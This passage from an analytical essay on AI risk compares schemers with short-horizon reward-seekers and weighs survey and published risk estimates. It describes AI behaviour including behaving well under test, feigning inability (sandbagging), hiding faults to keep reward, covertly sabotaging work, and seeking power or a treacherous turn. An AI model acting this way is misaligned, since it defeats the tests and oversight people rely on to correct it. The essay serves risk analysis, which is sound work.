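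It also matters for the choice of remedy. Against extremal Goodhart, Garrabrant recommends options that score well but not so well that they lead into unfamiliar territory. Against an adversary, he tentatively suggests nearly the opposite, that the principal should choose a very simple measure and optimize it so hard that the adversary has no room to add anything. If the measure is how soon a plan gets someone to Mars, a plan that first builds a hostile superintelligence may lose to one that just builds a rocket. But the fastest rocket would probably accelerate hard enough to kill its passengers, which is an extremal Goodhart failure.

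Anyone who applies the label "adversarial Goodhart" to a model has already assumed the first premise, because a model gets its aims largely from training and the label doesn't explain where those aims come from.

### A reward-seeker with no long-term plan

Some models might pursue a high score on the current task and nothing beyond it. Carlsmith considers them dangerous, but much less so than schemers. The second argument applies to them only in part.

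| Premise | Reward-seeker with no long-term plan |
|---|---|
| It has long-term aims that nobody chose | It has an aim that nobody chose, but the aim ends with the task |
| It behaves well under test to protect its aims | It behaves well if that earns reward, and has nothing later to protect |
| Tests don't reveal its aims | Ordinary tests don't, but a believable offer of reward for misconduct would |
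| It acts once it can succeed | Only if success would come before the task ends |

If an AI takeover won't be possible for at least six months, a reward-seeker whose tasks last a week has no reason to prepare for one. It would report other systems' takeover plans if that earned it reward. It also has no reason to hide its abilities when people can check the result. Carlsmith's example is a request to hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. A reward-seeker would do its best, while a schemer might pretend it couldn't.

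When people can't check the result, a reward-seeker's work may still be bad. Carlsmith compares it to software a contractor designed to impress a boss who knows nothing about programming. A schemer's work could be more like software that secretly embezzles from the company. The boss may miss either problem, but the embezzlement is much worse.

These limits weaken as tasks get longer, because a model with a year-long task has time to plan a good deal. They might also fail for a model whose goal is to keep the number that records its reward from ever changing. Such a model would have a reason to guard that number indefinitely, and might seek as much power as any schemer.

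A reward-seeker fits the first argument better. It optimizes the measure flexibly and will hide a fault if revealing it would reduce its reward, so the gap is more likely to widen and less likely to be corrected. Christiano sees no clear distinction between systems whose measure has broken down completely and systems that aren't pursuing the measure at all.

### How the weight is divided

For their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers which scenario would be to blame if AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and 75 replied. The options were five scenarios and "other". Respondents gave about half of the probability to three scenarios combined: the two in Christiano's essay and one in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. War and misuse together received about a quarter, and "other" received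 the remaining quarter. These specialists therefore placed much of the probability on scenarios other than the treacherous turn.

Estimates of the total risk of AI catastrophe don't isolate the adversarial variant. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. Both figures include catastrophes from systems that seek power without scheming.

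The adversarial variant's share of the risk depends mostly on the first premise of the second argument, that a schemer arises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first argument gives a 2% chance of catastrophe and that a schemer, if one arises, has a one-in-five chance of escaping detection and succeeding. With Carlsmith's 25% for scheming, the second argument adds 5 percentage points and accounts for about 70% of the total. With Belrose and Pope's 0.1%, it adds 0.02 points and accounts for about 1%. The two published estimates don't describe exactly the same event, but a 250-fold difference in one premise will affect the result more than the other inputs in almost any such calculation.

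The adversarial variant supports the third premise, that tests don't reveal the danger. If systems didn't respond to being tested, developers could again treat clean results as evidence of safety, and the second argument would lose its main reason for expecting the danger to stay hidden. The variant doesn't support the first premise, because it describes what a system with other aims will do, not how it came to have them. It also doesn't show that the system could succeed, which depends on the system's power and how well people guard against it.

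If someone proved that no model schemes, the first three premises of the first argument would be unaffected, and so would Critch's story. If training scores captured everything people value, the first premise of that argument would be false, but a schemer could still earn a perfect score and wait to pursue its own goals.
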